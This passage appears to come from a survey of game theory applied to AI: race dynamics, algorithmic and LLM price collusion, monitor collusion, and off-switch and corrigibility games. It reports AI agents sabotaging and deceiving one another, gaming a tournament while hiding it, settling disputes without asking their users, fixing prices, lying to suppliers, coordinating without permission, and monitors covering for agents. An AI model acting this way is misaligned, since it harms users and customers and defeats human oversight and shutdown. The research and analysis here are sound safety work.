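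| Its own level only | 33% |
| Both teams' levels | 42% |

If the teams know nothing, each expects to win half the time. A team that cuts its safety from 100% to 99% raises its chance of winning by half a percentage point. It also adds half a percentage point of disaster risk, because it wins half the time and its system then fails 1% of the time. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team cuts safety.

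If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts safety more, because it needs the advantage and has little to lose from extra risk when it will probably lose anyway. If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. Suppose the stronger team leads by 0.1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.4, and would want to, since it has nothing to lose. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.1, which brings a 90% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could be completely safe.

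Halving the enmity between teams lowers the risk in the bottom row from 42% to 23%. Extra teams usually raise the risk. With five teams that know nothing about their capabilities, the probability of disaster is 60% rather than 0. An exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner among many teams is then unlikely to be weak.

The finding about information depends on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping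 pace with safety research is. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria, as in the Stag Hunt.

Here secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build up a lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to break from a slow pace. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, too, the threat of a response keeps the players cooperating. Armstrong and colleagues left no room for a response in their model, so the leader could use information about its rivals only to decide how much safety to give up. Whether openness between AI companies is dangerous therefore depends on whether they can still change course after learning how far the others have got.

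Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much rivalry speeds up AI development. In the model, three companies race from the point where AI can automate software engineering for machine learning to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that this takes them 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the model would match the assumed speed. Gan then calculates that if a common rule set one pace for all three companies, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%.

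Gan's comparison between policies is more useful than the exact figures. If one company slows down alone, the others slow only partly, so the world gets only part of the benefit. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but, according to Gan, sets no limit on speed. In the model, such an agreement can reduce risk by improving safety work, but it doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much as before from being faster.

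All of these models simplify who is racing and who gets hurt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players, though it acknowledges that more companies and states may be involved. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models play rival companies in a race. Unsafe development moves a company 1.5 steps per round instead of 1, and the risk this builds up can harm only the winner. The game therefore leaves out the main concern in the other models, that one company's haste endangers everybody.

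### Is it really a race?

Some people object that AI development is not a race, or that it becomes one only because people believe it is. An example shows how both could be right. Suppose two AI companies are competing for a prize worth 100. If both are careful, each can expect 50. If only one rushes, it wins the prize unless there is a disaster, and the other gets nothing. If both rush, each has a 50% chance of winning the prize, again unless there is a disaster.

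Against a careful rival, a company does better by rushing only if 100 times the chance of avoiding disaster is more than 50. If the companies think that rushing alone leads to disaster less than half the time, each does better by rushing whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they think disaster is more likely than that, they are in a kind of Stag Hunt, where each rushes only if it expects the other to. In that case, persuading both companies that a race is on would be enough to start one.

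The example also assumes that the company that comes second gets nothing. If that company would benefit from a rival's safe success, as many people presumably would, it has less reason to rush, even if the rival rushes.

Competition may not always work against safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that legal liability and the value of reliable products can push companies toward safety, and that the effects have to be established case by case. The race models mostly leave out these incentives. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety only lowers a team's chances of winning, and in Gan's model, customers don't affect the companies' payoffs.

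In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The executives' statements are weak evidence that their companies are in a Stag Hunt and would slow down if they trusted one another. Fearon's reasoning applies here, because a company that intended to keep racing would also want its rivals to slow down and could easily make the same statement.

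*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. If companies really do face a prisoner's dilemma, that risk is a reason to oppose rules that bind only some competitors and to support rules that bind all of them. If they face a Stag Hunt, warning about the risk may itself prevent an agreement that would have made everyone safer. Which game they are playing depends on what they believe about the danger and about one another, so we can't determine it from the models.

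### Three agents and one program

One experiment in Anthropic's 2026 study of groups of agents produced open conflict. The researchers told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same program on the same server, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated this 120 times with each model. They had seen similar behaviour in real use.

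With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own, and sometimes disguised what they were doing. Each run had one of four outcomes: one agent shut the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three accepted a truce, or the conflict did not end within the four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or not at all.

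A stake that can't be divided fits the set-up best of the causes discussed above. The server needed one version of the program, and an agent told to produce it in Rust gains nothing from a version that is one-third Rust. Drawing lots would still have been better than fighting. If a fight leaves the program unusable in a quarter of cases, and each agent is otherwise equally likely to win, each succeeds 25% of the time by fighting and 33% by drawing lots. They could also have stopped and asked a person which language to use, as the agents in many of the truces did.

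The agents didn't know one another's orders, but unlike the two sides in the lawsuit, they had little to lose by sharing them. An agent could have left a note saying that somebody had told it to use Rust. The agents could also have found out what was going on by asking, but they didn't. According to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 similarly kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. The programming agents that left messages unread failed in a similar way, even though they weren't rivals.

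Once the fighting had started, a commitment problem made it harder to stop. The first agent to shut the others out could finish its task, so pausing to negotiate was risky. More capable models could exploit this faster. In some runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent took control by force, then gave it back and agreed to a truce. The 98% therefore describes only how the runs ended, and some were violent before that. A player that cared only about finishing its own task would not have given back control, so these agents seem to have given weight to something else, such as the other agents' work or what the people in charge would have wanted.

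Mythos 5 nearly always made peace, and the older models seldom did. Since every model had the same task, this difference must come from the models rather than the structure of the game. General ability alone doesn't explain it, as Anthropic also notes, because the skills that help an agent understand its rivals also help it defeat them.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament to see which language gave the fastest program. The bargaining problem then returned in a milder form, as the agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but that Rust was likely to win, and reminded itself not to be caught doing so. The losing agents accepted the result and gave up the tasks their users had set them. This was better for the program than an endless fight, but two of the three users got an outcome their agents had negotiated without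 asking them.

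## When is cooperation between AI agents the harm?

The agents that settled their dispute with a tournament cooperated well, but at the expense of two of their users. In markets, customers usually bear the cost of cooperation, because sellers who cooperate can all charge more. Economists have a simple model of when such cooperation can last, and researchers have used versions of it to test learning programs and language models.

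### How sellers keep a price high

Suppose three sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $10 per unit. Every week, 120 customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller, at any price up to $20. If several sellers tie, they share the customers equally. Economists call this Bertrand competition.

If all three charge $20, each sells 40 units and makes $400 a week. A seller that cuts its price to $19.99 gets all 120 customers and makes almost $1,200. The others can win them back at $19.98, and so on. The undercutting stops only when the price falls to about $10, because any further cut would bring a loss. This is the equilibrium when the sellers compete only once, and two sellers are enough to reach it.

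When the game repeats, they can do better with the grim trigger strategy described above. Each charges $20 until somebody undercuts, and from then on they all charge $10. Let *M* be the sellers' total weekly profit at the high price, *n* the number of sellers and *δ* the discount factor. A seller that keeps to the high price gets *M*/*n* every week, which is worth (*M*/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) in all. A seller that undercuts gets almost *M* once and nothing afterwards. Keeping to the high price is at least as good when

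(*M*/*n*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *M*.

Dividing by *M* and multiplying by 1 − *δ* gives 1/*n* ≥ 1 − *δ*, or

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold discount factor is 1/2 for two sellers, 2/3 for three and 7/8 for eight. With a discount factor of 0.8, three sellers can hold the price, because each seller's $400 a week is worth $2,000 in the long run, while undercutting is worth only $1,200. Eight sellers would each make $150 a week, worth $750 in the long run, so each would rather undercut.

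Since *M* cancels out, the threshold is the same for every price between $10 and $20. The model, like the folk theorem, therefore doesn't predict which price the sellers will choose.

The discount factor also depends on how fast sellers react. A factor of 0.8 per week is about 0.97 per day, so eight sellers who can't hold a price when they respond weekly could hold it if they responded daily. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) points out that pricing software makes undercutting less attractive by shortening the time in which a seller can profit from it.

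In this example the customers lose exactly what the sellers gain, $1,200 a week. If some customers stopped buying at $20, the customers would lose more than the sellers gained.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would discover such an arrangement by themselves. Two programs sold similar products, and each chose one of 15 prices in every period. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating how much profit each price will eventually bring, given the prices both sellers charged last time. The table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. A program starts by choosing prices at random, updates one entry after each period, and gradually shifts to the prices with the highest estimates. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody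 told them to collude or told them how customers would respond to prices.

The researchers measured profit on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is what a monopolist owning both sellers would make. The programs reached between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. In the version the researchers studied most closely, profit was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

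High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Waltman and Kaymak that gives some reason to suspect this. Its programs held back output, which raises prices, and they did so most when they were short-sighted or had no memory of past actions. Programs without a memory can't punish a rival for undercutting, so something other than the threat of punishment must have kept their prices up.

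Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and in most cases prices returned to their old level after five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the first cut was unprofitable for the program that made it. The researchers also lowered the discount factor, which reduced the weight the programs gave to future profits. In this market, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor is above about 0.4, and at 0.35 the programs' profit gain was only 16%. The gain was also small when the programs had no memory.

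This is good evidence that these programs had learned to collude in the strict sense, with punishments that made undercutting unprofitable. In about half of the sessions, each program's strategy was an exact best response to the other's on the path that play took, and in the rest it was usually close. But the punishments were seldom what a fully rational player would have chosen.

It is less clear whether the result matters outside the laboratory. At typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if a period lasts five minutes. A company could train its program in advance, but much of what the programs learned was specific to the partner they trained with. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level, in less than a tenth of the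 time the initial training took.

### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations there must disclose their prices, so researchers could study the effects. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first had to work out which stations used the software. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, explain that the team looked for sudden changes in four habits: how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. If at least two habits changed within four weeks, the team counted the station as an adopter. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

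Stations that buy software may differ from the rest in ways that affect their profits. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software, since a brand's headquarters may encourage or subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to any one station.

They estimated that adoption raised a station's margin by about 15%, but only if it had local competitors. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, by almost 40%. An earlier working paper by Assad gave lower estimates, of 9% overall and 28% in two-station areas where both adopted, so the pattern is more certain than the size of the effect.

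This pattern makes collusion a plausible explanation. If the software had raised profits only by predicting demand better, it should have helped stations without competitors too. Where all stations used it, they also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow an increase. Matching a price cut is normal competition, but if sellers know that every cut will be matched immediately, they have little reason to make one.

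The researchers inferred from the stations' behaviour which ones had adopted pricing programs, and they couldn't see which programs the stations used. Rival stations may have learned separately to keep prices high, or they may have bought the same program from one supplier, which could have coordinated them. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any of the companies behaved anticompetitively.

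### Language models that set prices

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds, because they have already learned a good deal about business from their training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed pairs of GPT-4 agents for 300 periods in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent received recent prices and its own sales, and wrote notes to itself for the next period. Its main instruction was to maximise its user's long-run profit. The agents couldn't communicate, and neither was told that its rival was an AI system. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.92.

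The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged bold experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They averaged 1.69 with the second and were substantially higher with the first, where profits came close to a monopolist's. A shopkeeper could easily choose the first version without thinking of collusion.

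In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. Prices averaged 1.79, and the agents' profit gain was about 43% on the scale that Calvano and colleagues used.

The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. They warned against starting one in some of their notes, although only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and had it choose a price again. The warning raised prices slightly, by 0.039 on average, or about 5% of a monopolist's mark-up over cost. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount.

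The evidence of punishment is weaker here than in the Q-learning experiment. With the first version of the instructions, when one agent lowered its price by 10 cents, the other's next price was only about 1 cent lower on average, which is a mild deterrent. The researchers also told some agents that earlier profit is always better than later profit, which in theory should make collusion harder. The agents charged the same as before, so they were probably not calculating whether collusion would be profitable.

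Whether this counts as collusion depends on the definition. Fish and colleagues include any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to. Calvano and colleagues require a system of rewards and punishments, and by that standard the evidence that language models collude is only suggestive. Customers pay the same either way, but high prices may last longer if rivals punish undercutting. A company that is punished for undercutting will learn to stop, whereas if the high prices are just a habit, the first company to undercut will profit and its rivals will have to follow.

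Agents can also collude on things other than a seller's price. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. When told that lower bids mean lower payments, the agents bid well below the item's value, at the auctioneer's expense. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that agents in a market with several products divided the market between them.

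In 2026, Anthropic tested larger groups, in which three to eight agents sold a product with the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one warned the others in the first round that a price war would hurt everybody's margins, and offered to coordinate who served which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

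Anthropic counts both results as collusion. The first is clear, but the second would be more convincing if Anthropic gave the prices, because sellers who compete until the price falls to cost also end up charging the same amount. In the model above, communication doesn't change the threshold, since a seller gains as much from undercutting after making a promise as before. But communication does help the sellers settle on one of the many prices they could sustain.

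### Cartels in a vending machine test

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, models run competing vending machines at the same location and try to make as much money as they can. They can also message each other. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there to fix prices. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.6 and two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, engaged in practices such as forming cartels, lying about refunds and using control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

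Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training on business tasks and training meant to make Claude harder for hostile agents to exploit. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8, and Anderson writes that the behaviour then disappeared. Andon Labs' own results are more mixed. It no longer found deception or attempts to gain power over competitors, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one case it agreed on prices with its rivals and charged about 34% more for its main drinks. It also threatened a price war if rivals charged less than agreed.

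Opus 4.8 was also much easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7. We would expect this if the training that Opus 4.8 lacked had protected Opus 4.7 from exploitation, but the two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training.

The improvement didn't carry over to every later model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. Fable 5 also lied to a supplier about having a cheaper offer elsewhere.

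Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later run in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed for a simulated year and exchanged emails under pseudonyms. All three paid $1.50 for a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, and when the others agreed, it immediately charged $2.14 (Reece, 2026). As the single-round model predicts, Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin for a chance to take its rivals' customers. At first, the broken agreement saved customers one cent a bottle.

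Andon Labs notes that the models often know they are in a simulation, so they may treat price-fixing as a move in a game that harms nobody. Opus 4.8 once turned down a deal because it was "probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks the model seemed to decline unethical actions more from fear of the consequences than on principle. If so, its behaviour in a real market may depend on whether it expects to get caught.

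### What competition law can reach

The law in most countries prohibits agreements between competitors, and authorities have traditionally looked for evidence that the companies communicated. High prices alone are not enough, because it is hard to be certain what caused them. Clark and Ershov concluded in 2023 that companies that independently adopt pricing software would not break the law in most countries, even if their programs then learned to keep prices high.

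In one version of Anthropic's pricing game, agents can message one another privately. If they agree on a minimum price, their messages are the kind of evidence that authorities look for, although a court would still have to decide whether a company is bound by an agreement that none of its staff knew about. In the other version, agents only watch one another's public prices and leave no such evidence, so authorities could miss any coordination between them.

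Cases in which competitors use the same software are easier to investigate, because the software's supplier connects them. In 2022 and 2023, plaintiffs in the United States filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They claimed that landlords had used it to coordinate on higher rents.

By 2026, US officials were warning companies that they couldn't blame their software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department as saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was telling companies to understand how their pricing systems work, but his speech didn't change what counts as an illegal agreement. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Fish and colleagues still describe collusion that nobody designed as the hardest kind to regulate. An honest merchant may not notice it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether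 it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in their experiment.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that punish price cuts. Calvano and colleagues add that courts could demand access to a suspect program and test it the same way, which they can't do with a human manager. Such tests would work best for programs with fixed rules. Changing a few words in a language model's instructions can substantially change the prices it sets, so testing it with one set of instructions may reveal little about how it would behave with another.

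### Agents that should have stayed separate

The definition of collusion also covers agents outside markets that coordinate when their developers wanted them to work independently. In 2026, OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute each reported that AI agents in cybersecurity tests had coordinated with one another without permission. In OpenAI's case, the agents attacked another company, Hugging Face.

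The pricing model explains little about these incidents, because the agents weren't rivals cooperating only to avoid punishment. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that one important cause was training models to work as subordinates of a coordinating agent. This may have made them too ready to defer to other agents.

Such coordination matters for AI safety because many safety schemes use one AI system to check another. For instance, a monitor may review an agent's actions and report problems, or two models may look for mistakes in each other's work. These schemes assume that the systems won't cover for each other.

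The assumption can fail even if the scheme rewards honest reporting. Suppose two models review each other's work every day, and each day's work contains a flaw that people would miss. A model gets 3 points for its work and 1 more for reporting the other's flaw, but loses 3 if the other reports its own:

| | Second model keeps quiet | Second model reports |
|---|---|---|
| First model keeps quiet | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
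| First model reports | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the designers want both players to defect. If the models meet once and care only about points, both report. If they meet every day and remember what happened, they can sustain silence when the discount factor is at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or 1/3, by the formula for repeated prisoner's dilemmas. This threshold is lower than the one two sellers need to hold a price. Doubling the bonus for a report raises the threshold to 2/3, but it also gives the models more reason to report flaws that don't exist.

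Adding monitors helps only if they miss different problems. If each of two monitors misses 10% of problems and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of problems get past both. Two copies of one model may miss the same problems, in which case the second adds nothing and 10% still get through. If the monitors collude with the agent they are watching, they could let everything through.

Anderson recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from a different family. This should reduce shared blind spots, but it may not prevent collusion, since the three models that agreed on a minimum price for drinks came from three different companies. Anderson also warns that punishing agents whenever a monitor catches them may teach them to hide their behaviour better or to collude with the monitor.

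There is less evidence of collusion with monitors than of collusion between sellers. Anderson thinks it is unclear whether bad behaviour that spreads among agents can also spread to the systems that monitor them, and cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found such spread easy to limit for now.

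## What changes when one of the players is a person?

If AI monitors may cover for the agents they watch, a person can keep the final say, including the power to switch an agent off. But people are harder to model as players than pricing programs are. They can't write down exactly what they want, so a machine has to work out their payoffs from what they say and do. They make mistakes, and they may treat a partner differently when they know it is a machine.

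### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a machine receive the same payoff, which is the value of the outcome to the person. Only the person knows that value, so the machine has to learn it by watching, asking, or proposing something and seeing how the person reacts. For instance, a household robot that doesn't know whether its owner wants tea or coffee can watch which tin the owner reaches for. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) traces the idea to two groups that introduced it independently in 2014 and 2016.

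Developers usually train chatbots by first estimating from people's ratings which answers people like, then training the model to score well by that estimate. In an assistance game, the machine keeps learning while it acts, so it has a reason to ask a question whenever the answer could change its next action. Such games are hard to solve by computer, but Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 system by Laidlaw and colleagues that gave effective help in the video game Minecraft, where the person could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

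### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that uncertainty about the goal can remove this reason. The game is an assistance game about a single action. The machine can take the action at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

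Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. The person knows the true value.

| Machine's choice | Action is good (60%) | Action is bad (40%) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the person stops the action exactly when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This advantage comes from the information in the person's decision, so it would disappear if the switch went off at random.

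Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting yields

0.6 × 10(1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10*e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This beats acting at once only while *e* is below 0.4, the probability that the action is bad. Whatever the odds, if the possible gain and loss are equal, the machine should wait when the person's chance of choosing wrongly is lower than the chance that the action is bad. If the machine calculates a 99% chance that the action is good, it would therefore wait only for a person who errs less than 1% of the time.

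Sometimes a machine is right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The danger is a machine that is wrongly certain that a harmful action is good. If it also thinks that people sometimes err, it will go ahead and treat any attempt to stop it as a mistake. The result therefore protects people only if the machine is appropriately unsure.

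People's mistakes may also follow a pattern. Someone who is too busy to read the machine's requests might approve them all. Waiting for an answer then yields 2, no more than acting at once. Even if the person judges perfectly, asking is worthwhile only if it takes little of their time. If each question takes up time worth 5 points to the person, waiting yields 1, less than acting at once.

The game also ends after one decision. A machine with a hundred tasks left would lose the value of all of them if the person switched it off over one bad plan, so it may have a reason to stay on and propose a different plan. A third button, meaning "don't do this, but stay on", would help, because pressing "off" would then show that the person wanted none of the other plans either.

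### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI agent has some code for deleting a person's files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code works properly on only one of the two. The person knows the version but can't judge the code, while the agent knows which version the code is for but not which one the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both players:

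| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person has to decide by the version alone. On average, the code is worth −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the person allows it only on 2.0. The average payoff over the four combinations is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

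They do better if the agent asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, which gives an average payoff of (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4, or 7/4. So an agent that has exactly the same goals as a perfectly rational person sometimes does best to bypass the off switch.

Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent should always ask if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the agent should ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. This raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the agent still always asked.

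The problem disappears if the agent can tell the person everything it has seen. In the first example, the person could then allow the code only when it matched the computer, for an average payoff of 2. Partial communication is a less reliable fix. Garber and colleagues show that in some games, adding a single possible message makes the agent switch from always asking to almost never asking.

In all of these optimal plans, the person gains on average when the agent doesn't ask. But someone who saw only that the agent had bypassed its off switch couldn't tell whether it had done so for the person's benefit.

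An agent that lets people correct it or shut it down is called corrigible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a way to make an agent corrigible without relying on its doubts about what people want. The agent has five goals in strict order: wait for the person's decision, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and only then do the task well. The goals are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for bypassing the person. With the deletion code, this agent would always ask, even if asking lowered the average payoff.

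Nayebi also proves that an agent can be corrigible without being beneficial, since it will do harm if the person approves harmful actions. The proof that people benefit on average therefore requires the person to always refuse an action that looks worse than shutting down, which is hard for someone with many requests to review.

### Asking and trusting

*The Oversight Game* treats a person's attention as scarce. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act by itself or ask for review, and at the same time the person chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person is overseeing. Overman and Bayati give the person no way to override an agent that doesn't ask, because they want to study cases in which forcing the agent to stop is impossible or impractical.

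In one of their tests, an unsafe action costs 50 points, asking costs 0.1 and overseeing costs 0.1, and both players bear the total. If the agent is about to do something unsafe, the payoff to each is:

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts by itself | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

This single step has two equilibria. In one, the agent asks and the person oversees. In the other, the agent acts and the person trusts it. The first is far better for both, but the second can persist because it is pointless to ask a person who isn't looking or to watch an agent that doesn't ask. Overman and Bayati prove that if the players have some way to avoid all unsafe actions, one of the safe arrangements uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce its own burden by changing alone without allowing unsafe actions. The proof doesn't guarantee that the players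 will find this arrangement.

They also show that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking, the person can't lose from the change, provided two conditions hold. First, the game must be a potential game, in which a single function gives how much any player gains by changing only their own choice. Second, the person must not get some separate benefit from being asked. Both conditions hold when the agent and the person have identical payoffs.

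If the payoffs instead include private terms of up to *κ* points per step, the person can lose at most 4*κ*/(1 − *δ*), where *δ* is the discount factor. With *κ* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.99, the limit is 40 points, almost as much as the penalty for an unsafe action. The actual loss may be far smaller, but the guarantee is weak for long tasks unless the two payoffs are almost the same.

Overman and Bayati first tested the game on a grid with patches of lava that the agent hadn't encountered in training. The simulated overseer didn't know the agent's destination and could only choose a random safe move. The two players learned to avoid the lava completely, with interventions in about 28% of steps. The second test used 144 office and household scenarios, such as a request to place a first trade that left out the amount and whether to buy or sell. One language model played the agent and another played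 the person. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky points and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the overseer's choices were similar. Both players were programs trained on the same reward, so the test is weak evidence about whether a real person would stay alert.

### Several agents and one off switch

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines whether agents that accept shutdown individually still accept it when they work side by side. Each agent has its own action, and all the agents choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off. One person oversees them all, sees the true value of every option the agents have left open, and is more likely to choose the better ones. The agents all receive the same true payoff but may have different beliefs about it. They know one another's beliefs but can't communicate.

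Agrawal and colleagues call an agent individually corrigible if, when all the others are off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. A group is corrigible if it is an equilibrium for everyone to wait, and if there is no equilibrium in which some agent would do worse by waiting. (They consider only equilibria in which no agent randomises.)

In their example, a company has two advertising campaigns. An agent controls each one, and a marketing manager can stop both. If both campaigns run, they share the budget 40/60, so their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 if it runs alone and the other to be worth −0.48. Both are quite unsure, with a standard deviation of 1. Given how often the manager errs, the agents expect these payoffs:

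| | Second agent acts | Second agent waits | Second agent switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent acts | **−0.10, 0.10** | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| First agent waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| First agent switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting, so each is corrigible on its own. But if the second agent is on and waits, the first expects slightly more from acting (0.41) than from waiting (0.39), because if it waited, the manager might run only the second agent's campaign, which the first expects to lose money. Once the first agent acts, the second also expects more from acting (0.10) than from waiting (0.03). The only equilibrium is for both to launch without asking, although each expects a better result if both wait.

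This failure depends on the manager's mistakes. In the example, the manager would approve a single campaign worth 1 only about 73% of the time. If the manager always picked the best option, the problem would disappear, because waiting would still let the manager choose whatever the agent would have done.

Whether a group of agents is corrigible also depends on how the values of their actions combine. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if the joint value is the sum of the individual values, a group of any size is corrigible exactly when each of its members is. The other agents' actions then add the same amount whatever a given agent does, so they don't affect its choice.

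For other combinations, the question is how much an agent's action adds when the other agent acts. If the agent's belief about this amount follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it is willing to wait when

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/(2*β*),

where *β* measures how error-prone the person is. With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait. But if running both actions brings a bonus of 0.15 on top of their sum, the agent expects to add 0.55 and no longer waits.

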